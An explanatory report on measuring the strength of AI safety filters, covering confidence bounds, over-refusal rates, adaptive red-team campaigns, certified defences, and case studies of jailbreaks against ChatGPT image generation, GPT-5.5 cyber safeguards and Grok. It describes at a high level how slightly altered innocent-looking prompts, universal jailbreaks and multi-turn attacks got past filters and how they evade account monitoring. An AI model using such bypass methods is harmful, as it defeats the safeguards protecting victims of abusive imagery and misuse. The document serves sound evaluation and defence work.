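Readers can often work out the counts from the percentages anyway. For extremism, OpenAI reports that with both new versions, 0.00% of prompts led to an unsafe image that the safeguards would have missed. The baseline's rate was 2.56%, which is one in 39. The other extremism percentages also fit 39 prompts, and no smaller number does. With zero failures in 39, the true rate could still be as high as 7.4%.

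The same method works for the other categories. The table shows the smallest counts that reproduce all nine percentages in each category, and the resulting bound for Sunburst. These counts are inferred from rounded figures, and OpenAI hasn't published them.

| Category | Unsafe images shown, as printed | Smallest counts that fit | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0 of 39 | 7.4% |
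| Political | 0.35% | 1 of 282 | 1.7% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 2 of 555 | 1.1% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1 of 193 | 2.4% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 3 of 467 | 1.7% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 3 of 265 | 2.9% |
| Other | 1.64% | 15 of 913 | 2.5% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2 of 118 | 5.2% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 7 of 245 | 5.3% |

Although extremism has the best score, it also has the worst error bound, so the filter could still perform worse on extremism than on anything else in the table.

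Larger counts, such as 78 prompts for extremism, would give the same percentages. But the smallest counts are quite plausible, because they add up to 3,077, the number of prompts that Arab 48 reports for OpenAI's next test, which covered Images 2.6. The overall percentages fit a slightly larger set of 3,112 prompts, the size of the test in the Images 2.0 card.

A bound on the miss rate of the filters alone has to be based on the number of violations they had to catch. For extremism, 33 of Sunburst's 39 prompts gave a safe picture and the filters blocked the other six. If all six would otherwise have been violations, the filters caught every one, but a miss rate of up to 39% remains possible. In the sexual category, they missed one of 173 violations. In the wrongdoing category, they missed seven of 32, or 22%. The pass rate there was still 97% because the generator mostly drew something harmless.

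OpenAI isn't unusual in leaving out counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine documents had enough information to correct for related prompts.

### Whether one version is safer than another

In the sexual category, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe image fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 0.52% for Sunburst. These rates are consistent with four failures and one failure in 193 prompts, which would be too few to establish a fourfold improvement.

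OpenAI tested such differences with McNemar's exact test, which suits this case because every version got the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which the two versions gave different results. If the versions are equally safe, each of these prompts is as likely to favour one version as the other. Suppose Sunburst's one failure was among the baseline's four. Then the versions differ on three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour, and a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance 25% of the time. Even five differing prompts, all favouring the same version, would miss the usual 5% threshold, so at least six are necessary.

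None of the differences in how often the system showed unsafe images reached that threshold, in any category or overall, but several differences in how it stayed safe did. Sunburst gave a safe picture for 77.0% of prompts, compared with 75.2% for the baseline, and the safeguards blocked correspondingly fewer. OpenAI didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. The two tables contain around 60, so about three would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed, although the comparisons overlap.

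A non-significant result doesn't show that two versions are equally safe. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. That figure assumes a separate sample of prompts for each system, and using the same prompts for both can reduce it. OpenAI's test could still easily have missed a real halving of the failure rate.

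The overall result also limits how many prompts can have failed on both versions. The percentages are consistent with 34 failures for Sunburst and 51 for the baseline. If nearly all of the 34 had been among the 51, the difference would have been highly significant. It wasn't, so at most about ten prompts can have failed on both. Most prompts that failed in one run therefore passed in the other, either because the versions have different weak points or because the outcome varies from run to run.

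Comparisons between cards are less reliable than comparisons within one. In the original Images 2.0 card, OpenAI reported that both filter layers would have missed 27 violations among 3,112 images in standard mode, or 0.9%. The later card gives a rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0, which is consistent with 51 of 3,112. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Between the two cards, OpenAI changed its evaluation to focus on the real harm in each output, which may explain part of the increase.

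Arab 48 gives no breakdown by category for Images 2.6, but the total number of prompts is enough to calculate the overall counts. The new Sunburst had 53 failures (1.72%) and the new Flare had 66 (2.14%). Both rates are higher than those in the 2.5 card, yet OpenAI found no significant overall difference between the releases. If OpenAI reran the old models for this comparison, their rates may have changed too, as the baseline's did before.

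### Over-refusal

A filter that blocks every request will pass every red-team test, and more testing will only tighten the bound on its failure rate. An evaluation should therefore report the pass rate together with an over-refusal rate, which is the share of policy-allowed requests that the filter blocks.

According to OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-4o's image generator, adding the chat model's refusals to the filters made the output safer but blocked more allowed requests. The size of each effect varied between the three test sets. The table gives the results as error rates.

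| Test set | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red-teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts like real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red-teamers' conversations, the refusals removed about a third of the unsafe outputs but more than doubled over-refusal. A buyer who saw only the share of safe outputs would consider the version with refusals better, though one who runs an art service might reasonably choose the version without them.

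The results for erotic content include sample sizes, so the scores can be converted to counts. On 927 automated conversations, they correspond to nine unsafe images without the refusals and seven with them. If OpenAI scored all 927 conversations for both measures, refusals of allowed requests rose by 15, from 116 to 131. The difference of two unsafe images could easily be chance, even if the refusals do help.

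Over-refusal also depends heavily on the test set. With filters and refusals together, it was 14.4% on the red-teamers' conversations and 0.7% on prompts that resemble real use. Red-teamers work close to the limits of the policy, where allowed and forbidden requests look alike, while most ordinary requests are far from those limits. The lower figure better predicts how often customers will complain, but the higher one is more relevant to people whose legitimate work involves nudity or violence, such as medical illustrators.

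The Images 2.5 card has no over-refusal rate. Every prompt in its tables was meant to produce a violation, so a reader can't tell how many allowed requests the safeguards would have blocked.

### Repeated tries

If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Combining this with the zero-failure bound gives a sobering result. After n attempts without a failure, 1 − p could still be as low as 0.05^(1/n). The chance that an attacker succeeds within k tries can therefore be as high as

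1 − 0.05^(k/n).

If none of 520 test prompts gets past the filter, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of getting through at least once is 44% for 100 tries and 95% for 520. A clean test is therefore weak evidence that the filter will stop an attacker who tries as often as the tester did.

The formula for k tries assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but some prompts succeed more often than others, and the average doesn't show this variation. The table below covers three invented systems, each with an average success rate of 1% on the first try. It shows the share of prompts that succeed at least once when an attacker keeps re-running them.

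| System | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One prompt in ten has a 10% chance, the rest have none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One prompt in 100 always works, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Only the first system follows the formula. In the other two, re-running a bad prompt doesn't help, so the formula greatly overstates the share of prompts that will eventually succeed. The four-picture test in *Mind the Gap* had the same pattern.

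An attacker who instead picks a new prompt at random for each try has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries against each of the three systems, because each try has a 1% average chance of success. The third system is the worst of the three against this attacker, who can reuse a working prompt and succeed every time.

Testers can distinguish a filter that fails at random from one that reliably fails on particular prompts by running each prompt several times and publishing how many prompts got past the filter once, twice and so on. A single average doesn't show this difference.

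### Why a campaign counts as one trial

The bounds so far treat each prompt as an independent trial, which suits a static test but not an adaptive search, where each attempt depends on the last. An expert who makes 100 such attempts may have pursued the same mistaken idea in all of them.

Kaur therefore treats the whole campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and use no information from the first. Counting each prompt as a trial would multiply the sample size by the number of prompts in the campaign, which always makes the result look better than it should.

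The bound for campaigns limits the share of similar campaigns that would succeed.

| Independent campaigns, all unsuccessful | Share that could still succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

About 183 people actively attacked Anthropic's early classifiers, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. If each person's work counts as one independent campaign, up to 1.6% of similar testers could still succeed. The bound would be much tighter if every query counted as a trial, but the queries weren't independent. Even 1.6% is optimistic, because someone who sent 15 queries counts as much as someone who worked for weeks.

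Few developers can afford 59 expert campaigns. A smaller number is still useful, because surviving a campaign that nearly always breaks weak filters is much stronger evidence than blocking one prompt from a list.

### What a failed search is worth

To weigh a failed search, a tester has to compare two possibilities, that the filter is weak and that it is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks a weak filter and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. When n independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the filter is weak change by the factor

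[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Kaur expresses this factor in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the odds that the filter is weak. If a campaign breaks 90% of weak filters and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides those odds by nine, which is about 3.17 bits.

The next table uses Kaur's examples, whose rates are illustrative, not measured. The last column, calculated from the bits, shows the remaining chance that the filter is weak, starting from even odds.

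| Test that found nothing | Trials | q₁ | q₀ | Bits | Chance that the filter is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | 520 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 | 44% |
| Very large fixed list | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 72.19 | Almost zero |
| One campaign that separates weak from acceptable | 1 | 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 10% |
| Five such campaigns | 5 | 90% | 10% | 15.85 | 0.002% |
| Five campaigns that break almost everything | 5 | 90% | 85% | 2.92 | 12% |

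A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match the single campaign in the third row. The campaigns in the last row succeed just as often against weak filters, but they also break most acceptable filters. When one of these campaigns fails, luck is almost as likely an explanation as a good filter, so a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a search useful for assurance.

A search that rarely works is no better. If it breaks 5% of weak filters and 1% of acceptable ones, its failure provides only 0.06 bits of evidence, and someone who began with even odds would still put the chance of a weak filter at 49%. A tester therefore has to estimate q₁ by running the search against a filter known to be weak. Without this estimate, nobody can tell whether a failed search belongs in the third row or in this example. Kaur notes that developers often have suitable weak systems but almost never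 publish how well their searches do against them.

Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a filter known to be acceptable. If a tester can argue only for an upper bound on q₀, using that bound gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

Kaur also compares a run with no failures on 520 prompts to a run with exactly one failure. In this comparison, the weak system fails at the rate in the first column, and the acceptable system fails half as often.

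| Failure rate of the weak system | Clean run | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for safety | 2.77 bits for safety |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits for safety | 0.88 bits for safety |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for safety | 0.63 bits against |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for safety | 0.96 bits against |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits for safety | 0.996 bits against |

In the first row, a weak system would average more than five failures in 520 prompts, so even a run with one failure suggests the better system. Kaur writes that a clean result outweighs a single failure at the top of the table. A clean result is stronger evidence there, but the claim is easy to misread because both results favour safety. Near the bottom, a single failure is much more informative than a clean run, which is almost worthless as evidence.

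For rare failures, a longer list soon becomes impractical. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that a system is weak and considers releasing a weak system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's calculation, a test with no failures then needs 915 prompts if the weak system fails 1% of the time, 9,204 if it fails 0.1% of the time, and 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time. A text filter that guards against weapons development may well need a standard of around 0.01%. Adaptive campaigns or evidence from outside the test are more realistic ways to support a claim that the filter meets that standard.

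The preprint has a single author and appeared in July 2026. Kaur claims no mathematical novelty and credits the zero-failure bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). The formulas are therefore more trustworthy than their application, which depends on assumed failure rates and on trials being roughly independent. Kaur also writes that the evidence from the two kinds of campaign differs by two orders of magnitude, but the figures are 3.17 bits and about 0.58 bits, a factor of about five. The argument for testing a search on a weak filter still holds after this error is corrected.

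### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change of a stated kind can alter the filter's decision, so a tester doesn't need to search those changes for one that does.

For text, a method called erase-and-check protects against attackers who add tokens to the end of a harmful request. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, up to a limit of d tokens removed. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If an attacker has added d tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original request, so the system blocks the altered prompt whenever the filter would flag the original.

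The guarantee depends on how well the filter blocks plain requests, which a tester still has to measure. If the filter blocks all 520 independent plain requests in a test, it could still miss up to 0.57% of similar ones. The proof extends this bound to the same requests with any ending of up to d tokens added, including endings no search has tried.

The protection also increases over-refusal, because each harmless prompt has several chances to trigger a false alarm. With a limit of 20 tokens, the filter checks 21 versions of each prompt. If each version independently had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the filter would block 19% of harmless prompts. The versions of a real prompt are similar to each other, so the increase would be smaller, but the operator has to measure it.

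For image filters, randomised smoothing gives a comparable guarantee. The filter checks many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and the majority decides. Let σ be the strength of the noise (its standard deviation) and P the share of all possible noisy copies that the filter would flag. If P is more than half, the decision stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

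σ × Φ⁻¹(P).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Nobody can check every possible noisy copy, so P needs an error bound too. If the filter flags 1,000 copies out of 1,000, the zero-failure formula shows that P is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and the guarantee covers changes smaller than 2.75σ. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ at 0.25, the limit is a total change of about 0.69.

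This covers very little. A 512 by 512 pixel colour picture contains 786,432 values, and a change of that size spread evenly over them would alter each by less than 0.1% of its range, which nobody would see. The guarantee is useful for uploaded photos, whose pixels an attacker can adjust directly to mislead the filter. It does almost nothing against an attacker who changes the prompt, because the generator then produces a different picture, far outside the guaranteed distance. Erase-and-check has the same gap for text, because a reworded request no longer contains the original for the filter to uncover. Testing a filter against rewording therefore still requires a search.

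## Carrying the result over to the deployed filter

An error bound applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, against the same system. Attackers send other requests, and the live system keeps changing. Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use without an assumption that connects the two.

Suppose one kind of request always gets past a filter. It makes up 0.1% of the pool from which the tester draws prompts, but half of what attackers send to the product. A test of 520 prompts would have a 59% chance of including no such request. In that case, the tester would report an attack success rate of at most 0.57%, while half of the real attacks succeeded.

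A developer therefore has to argue that the test resembles real use. Kaur's comparison of common benchmarks with ordinary users' queries doesn't show how far the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Measuring that difference would take a large collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of no public one, but developers can look for attacks in their own logs.

### What can differ

In the table, "too high" means that the live product does worse than the test suggests.

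| What differs | Effect on the measured pass rate | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Either way | Run the same prompts on both versions, then a new search on the new one |
| Filter threshold | Too high if the live filter blocks less, too low if it blocks more | Recalculate the result from stored scores at the live threshold |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Too high if customers can replace the tested instructions with weaker ones | Repeat the test with no system prompt and with a permissive one |
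| App or API (the interface for other companies' software) | Too high if the tested route has more safeguards | Send the same attempts by every route |
| Image editing | Usually too high if the test used only written prompts | Measure uploads, combined pictures and repeated edits separately |
| Long conversations | Usually too high if the test used single requests | Run a search that can spread a request over many turns |
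| Languages | Usually too high if the test used only the filter's strongest language | Have native speakers write the requests and judge the results |
| Attackers who learn from each other | Too high, and more so over time | Give testers every published method and retest when a new one spreads |

Other differences make the live product look worse than it is. Adversarial tests use far harder prompts than most people send, and skilled testers who don't face bans should succeed more often than the average attacker. But these differences may not outweigh the errors in the table.

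Perfect scores on earlier models don't guarantee one on a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the share of answers that stayed within policy on difficult prompts. On extremism, three earlier models scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 92.5%. OpenAI says that most of the declines on this test were not statistically significant, so this one may be due to chance.

OpenAI also states openly in the card that it treats results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with a setting that uses more parallel computing. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could affect the risk.

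A single product can run several configurations at once, with different thresholds, system prompts or routes. For cybersecurity requests, OpenAI gives verified defenders more permissive access and can move suspicious accounts to stricter blocking. Its rules for acting against accounts also vary between products. An average result across these configurations may not be accurate for any of them, so each needs its own result.

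**Long conversations.** Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced an older jailbreak benchmark with one in which the attacker can probe, adapt and escalate over several turns. A tester also needs to specify whether a rate is per reply or per conversation. If 99.5% of replies stay within policy and failures are independent, about 10% of 20-reply conversations will contain at least one failure.

**Languages.** Translating an English test is a start, but it misses slang and local symbols like those that got past both filters in *CuRSE-Bench*.

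### When the final version goes untested

Even a thorough outside test may cover a version that never reaches users. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests before launch. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version OpenAI gave the institute had a configuration problem, and the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

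OpenAI also ran campaigns with other outside testers. It reports that the launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak found and verified in these campaigns. This is good evidence that the company fixed known problems, but it doesn't show how long a new search would take to find a jailbreak that works against the launch configuration.

### The ChatGPT image case

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got the latest public version of ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised pictures. Its researchers had slightly altered a popular prompt that people shared for its funny results. The altered prompt looked harmless and didn't specify what the pictures should show. One picture showed a dead young woman covered in blood, another showed a frightened woman tied up and gagged, and others showed nudity. All the people in them were AI-generated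 adults.

Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and pointed to its multiple layers of protection. Mindgard found that further small changes to the prompt still produced concerning pictures.

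This was separate from an earlier Mindgard finding about sexualised images of real and fictitious people. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company discovered that problem on 1 January, disclosed it to OpenAI on 28 January and published it on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the earlier problem too, but in June the researchers showed the BBC a new image made with a different approach.

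The latest relevant evaluation was probably the Images 2.0 card of 21 April, although the BBC names the chat model, GPT-5.4, but not the image model. OpenAI reported that 99.1% of attempts on a set of adversarial prompts ended safely, and warned in the card that the figures didn't represent ordinary traffic. It didn't claim that every prompt would be safe, so Mindgard's finding doesn't contradict the card. The BBC doesn't give the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate to compare with the card's.

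The case does show why the 99.1% was a poor guide to this kind of prompt. OpenAI had designed its test prompts to produce forbidden images, whereas Mindgard's prompt contained no forbidden request for a prompt filter to recognise, so the output filter had to catch the picture almost alone. In OpenAI's own test, the two layers together missed 3.9% of violations, but the image layer alone missed 12.7%. The 12.7% is the better starting point for innocent-looking prompts, though the pictures they produce may be easier or harder to recognise than those in the test.

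In its later card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI puts "jailbreak attempts" in a category called "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire and compromising pictures of real people, so a reader can't tell how well the newer system handles prompts like Mindgard's.

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (14 July 2026) reports that the jailbreak also worked on another company's product, xAI's chatbot Grok. A jailbreak published for one product should therefore prompt a retest of competing products.

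### The Grok case

Grok had already drawn worldwide criticism for producing sexualised images of women and children without their consent. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 3 February 2026) first reported the two rounds of tests that followed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the details.

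Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another to Grok. They told it that the people pictured hadn't consented and asked it to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases (82%), including 31 in which the reporters had also warned that the person was especially vulnerable. In the second round, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts (67%).

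X, Musk's social media company, announced the main restrictions on 14 January, the day the first round began, rather than between rounds.

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 | X announces restrictions on Grok's images |
| 14 to 16 | Reuters' first round, 45 of 55 |
| 21 | A Philippine agency says Grok's developer has promised that the app will stop manipulating content |
| 23 | Malaysia lifts its block on Grok after X confirms extra security measures |
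| 27 to 28 | Reuters' second round, 29 of 43 |

The German broadcaster DW reports that the restrictions of 14 January included measures, applied to all users, to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers could now create or edit images through that account. X also said it would block all users from creating images of real people in revealing clothing in places where they are illegal.

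The two commitments between the rounds were less specific. Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quotes a promise to end "any content manipulation", and The Sun Malaysia reports that the Malaysian regulator didn't specify the new measures. Neither statement mentions users in the US or the UK. X and xAI didn't tell Reuters what, if anything, they had changed between the rounds.

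The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of an improvement. If nothing had changed and every attempt were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The attempts weren't fully independent, because the same nine people wrote them. Reuters couldn't tell whether model changes, policy changes or randomness explained the lower rate.

How users accessed Grok made a clearer difference. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the public Grok account on X no longer produced the earlier flood of sexualised images, but the chatbot still produced such images when asked. A test of the public account alone could have given a high pass rate that didn't apply to the chatbot.

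Even the number of unsuccessful attempts may overstate the filter's effect. Across both rounds, 24 attempts produced no sexualised image of the subject, but Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In others, it didn't reply, returned a generic error or drew a different person. Some of these outcomes may have been faults that a second try would have overcome.

The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all refused. Those products therefore handled plain requests better than Grok did, but they might not withstand a search for prompts that get past their safeguards. Mindgard had found its first way past ChatGPT's safeguards on 1 January and didn't disclose it until the 28th. Reuters didn't request full nudity, so its results for Grok and the other chatbots don't measure how often they would generate the more explicit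 material covered by the EU ban.

### Keeping a claim current

The developer must first record the configuration it tested, including the versions of the model and filters, the thresholds, the system prompt, the route and the languages. Kaur's template for reporting a clean result has 22 fields to complete for each model and category of harm. These cover the search and the statistics well, but a developer would have to add fields for the filter's threshold, the system prompt and an expiry date.

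If the tested and live safeguards differ, Clymer and colleagues require the tested ones to be no stronger than the live ones. For example, a developer could test a filter at a slightly looser threshold than the threshold it deploys.

**Retesting.** The developer should decide in advance which events require a new test:

- a new model or filter, or a looser threshold
- a new feature, such as photo uploads or animated pictures
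- a new route, language or customer setting
- a published jailbreak that works on this product or a similar one
- a rise in reports from users or in failures found by monitoring

After every update, a program can replay stored attacks to check whether an old weakness has returned. After a major change, testers also need to run a new search for attacks. After a patch, testers should start with variations on the attack it was meant to stop. Mindgard ran this kind of test when it made small changes to its prompt.

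Some filters change too often for developers to run a full search after every update. The filters in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, for example, retrain daily. The developer could instead replay stored attacks daily, run full searches on a fixed schedule and separately measure how quickly it patches new attacks. The claim would then cover the updating process as well as the filter.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published principles and a template of questions for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It based them on tests before and after product launches.

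Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. A program then labelled the replies, and OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of them might break its harassment policy without other safeguards. The company expects a lower rate in the full product, but warns that user behaviour changes and that some of these estimates are significantly biased.

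After launch, reviewers can examine outputs that the filter allowed. A random sample will contain very few failures, so they may also want to sample more of the outputs that the filter nearly blocked. Suppose a service allows a million pictures in a month, 10,000 of them with scores close to the threshold. Reviewers check 1,000 of those 10,000 and find 20 failures, which suggests about 200 in that group. They also check 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. The upper bound on the failure rate there is 0.3%, so that group could still contain almost 3,000 failures. Most of the remaining uncertainty is therefore about pictures that the filter scored as clearly harmless.

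A live sample measures how often harm occurs, which depends on what people ask for as well as on the filter. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that a think tank analysed content Grok users generated in mid-January and found that an overwhelming majority of it depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is evidence of how people used Grok, but a sample of finished pictures doesn't include refused requests, so it can't be used to calculate an attack success rate.

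A bounty pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues also buys jailbreaks on black markets once their price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. A falling price is an early warning that a cost-to-break claim is about to become false. Someone also has to read the reports promptly. Mindgard's warning in May was a good reason to retest, but according to the researchers, OpenAI took more effective action only after journalists called.

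Some changes trigger no retest, such as the slow spread of a bypass method in private groups, so a safety claim should lapse after a fixed time. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no expiry date. One could be based on the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, whose one-month correction deadline requires the developer to forecast the risk at least a month ahead. A claim shouldn't extend beyond the period its forecast covers. For abusive images, one shared prompt can cause harm within hours, so a quick response to reports helps more than a short expiry date.

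### What account bans and monitoring add

Even if experts can break a filter, a developer can make an attack slower and riskier for the attacker by monitoring accounts over time. When an account reaches a set level of cyber risk, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes by hand. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict access to some capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. OpenAI calls this a "coarse tool" because legitimate security researchers can look like attackers.

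The benefit of banning accounts depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, the filter blocks the rest, and the operator bans an account after 20 blocked requests. An attacker would need about five accounts for each success. Someone who wants one abusive image might accept that, but someone who wants 50 technical answers would need about 250 accounts. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because requests that use it don't trigger blocks. The operator could then identify the user only by reviewing the conversations later.

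That review may miss the same things as the filter. For biological misuse, OpenAI uses its image-checking model's results as one signal for detecting suspicious patterns. If that model doesn't recognise a picture as dangerous, the picture adds nothing to the evidence against the account.

Several groups are largely beyond the reach of account enforcement:

- People who need only one success, since a ban comes after the harm.
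- People who can easily open, buy or steal another account.
- Users of another company's app, if that company doesn't tell the developer which end user sent each request. OpenAI's API has a field for this, and customers can choose whether to use it.
- People who run a downloaded model on their own computers.
- People who mean no harm. Someone who tries a popular prompt for fun and receives a picture of a murder has no plan for a ban to disrupt.

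A developer whose safety claim relies partly on bans should state which users it can't identify and how long a banned attacker takes to return.

### Two model statements

The products and numbers below are invented. The middle column, read from top to bottom, is a complete assurance statement. The right-hand column shows how a company might overclaim from the same test.

**A text filter against help with chemical weapons**

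| | Supported statement | Overclaimed version |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The result applies to filter 3.2 at threshold 0.40, protecting model 7.1 in the chat app with its standard system prompt. | Our AI has an advanced safety filter. |
| Attacker | The attacker is a novice with an ordinary account who can use published jailbreaks. | It stops bad actors. |
| Budget | Ten experienced testers worked separately. Each had 40 hours, an automated search tool, 6,000 queries and no account bans. | Experts attacked it 60,000 times. |
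| Judge | Two chemists who hadn't seen the filter's verdicts graded every answer the testers submitted. A campaign succeeded if one method drew useful answers to at least eight of ten questions. | Specialists checked the results. |
| Count | None of the ten campaigns succeeded. The best drew useful answers to three questions. The same procedure broke a deliberately weakened filter in nine of ten campaigns. | Not one attack worked. |
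| Bound | At 95% confidence, up to 26% of similar campaigns could succeed. | The filter is more than 99.99% safe. |
| Exclusions | The result doesn't cover trained chemists, other weapons, the API, languages other than English, or methods published after the test. | Customers can rely on it everywhere. |
| Expiry | The statement lapses after 60 days, or earlier if the model, filter, threshold or system prompt changes or a new universal jailbreak appears. | No date. |

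The "99.99%" counts all 60,000 queries as trials, when there were only ten independent campaigns.

**An image filter against sexual images of real adults**

| | Supported statement | Overclaimed version |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The result applies to image model 4.1 with prompt filter 2.0 and output filter 2.3, in the app at the default moderation setting. | Our image generator is safe. |
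| Attacker | The attacker has an ordinary account and one clothed photo of the victim, and writes in English. | Nobody can use it to make abusive images. |
| Budget | An adaptive search made 50 tries at each of 200 photos. Each photo showed a different adult volunteer, and the search started afresh each time. | We ran 10,000 attacks. |
| Judge | Three people who hadn't seen the filters' verdicts examined every picture returned. A picture failed if at least two judged it realistic, recognisable as the volunteer and sexually explicit. They ignored the volunteer's consent to the test. | Our AI grader checked the pictures. |
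| Count | The search got at least one forbidden picture of two of the 200 volunteers. It got three such pictures in total. | Only three pictures got through. |
| Bound | The measured rate is 1.0% of volunteers. At 95% confidence, the true rate for similar attacks could be as high as 3.1%. | The filter is 99.97% safe. |
| Exclusions | The result doesn't cover children, drawings, video, the API, other languages, repeated edits, or attackers who make more than 50 tries or use methods published after the test. | It protects everyone. |
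| Expiry | The statement lapses after 30 days, or earlier if the model, either filter or the editing tools change or a working bypass becomes public. | No date. |

The "99.97%" is the pass rate per try, while the supported statement gives the risk to each person whose photo an attacker uploads.
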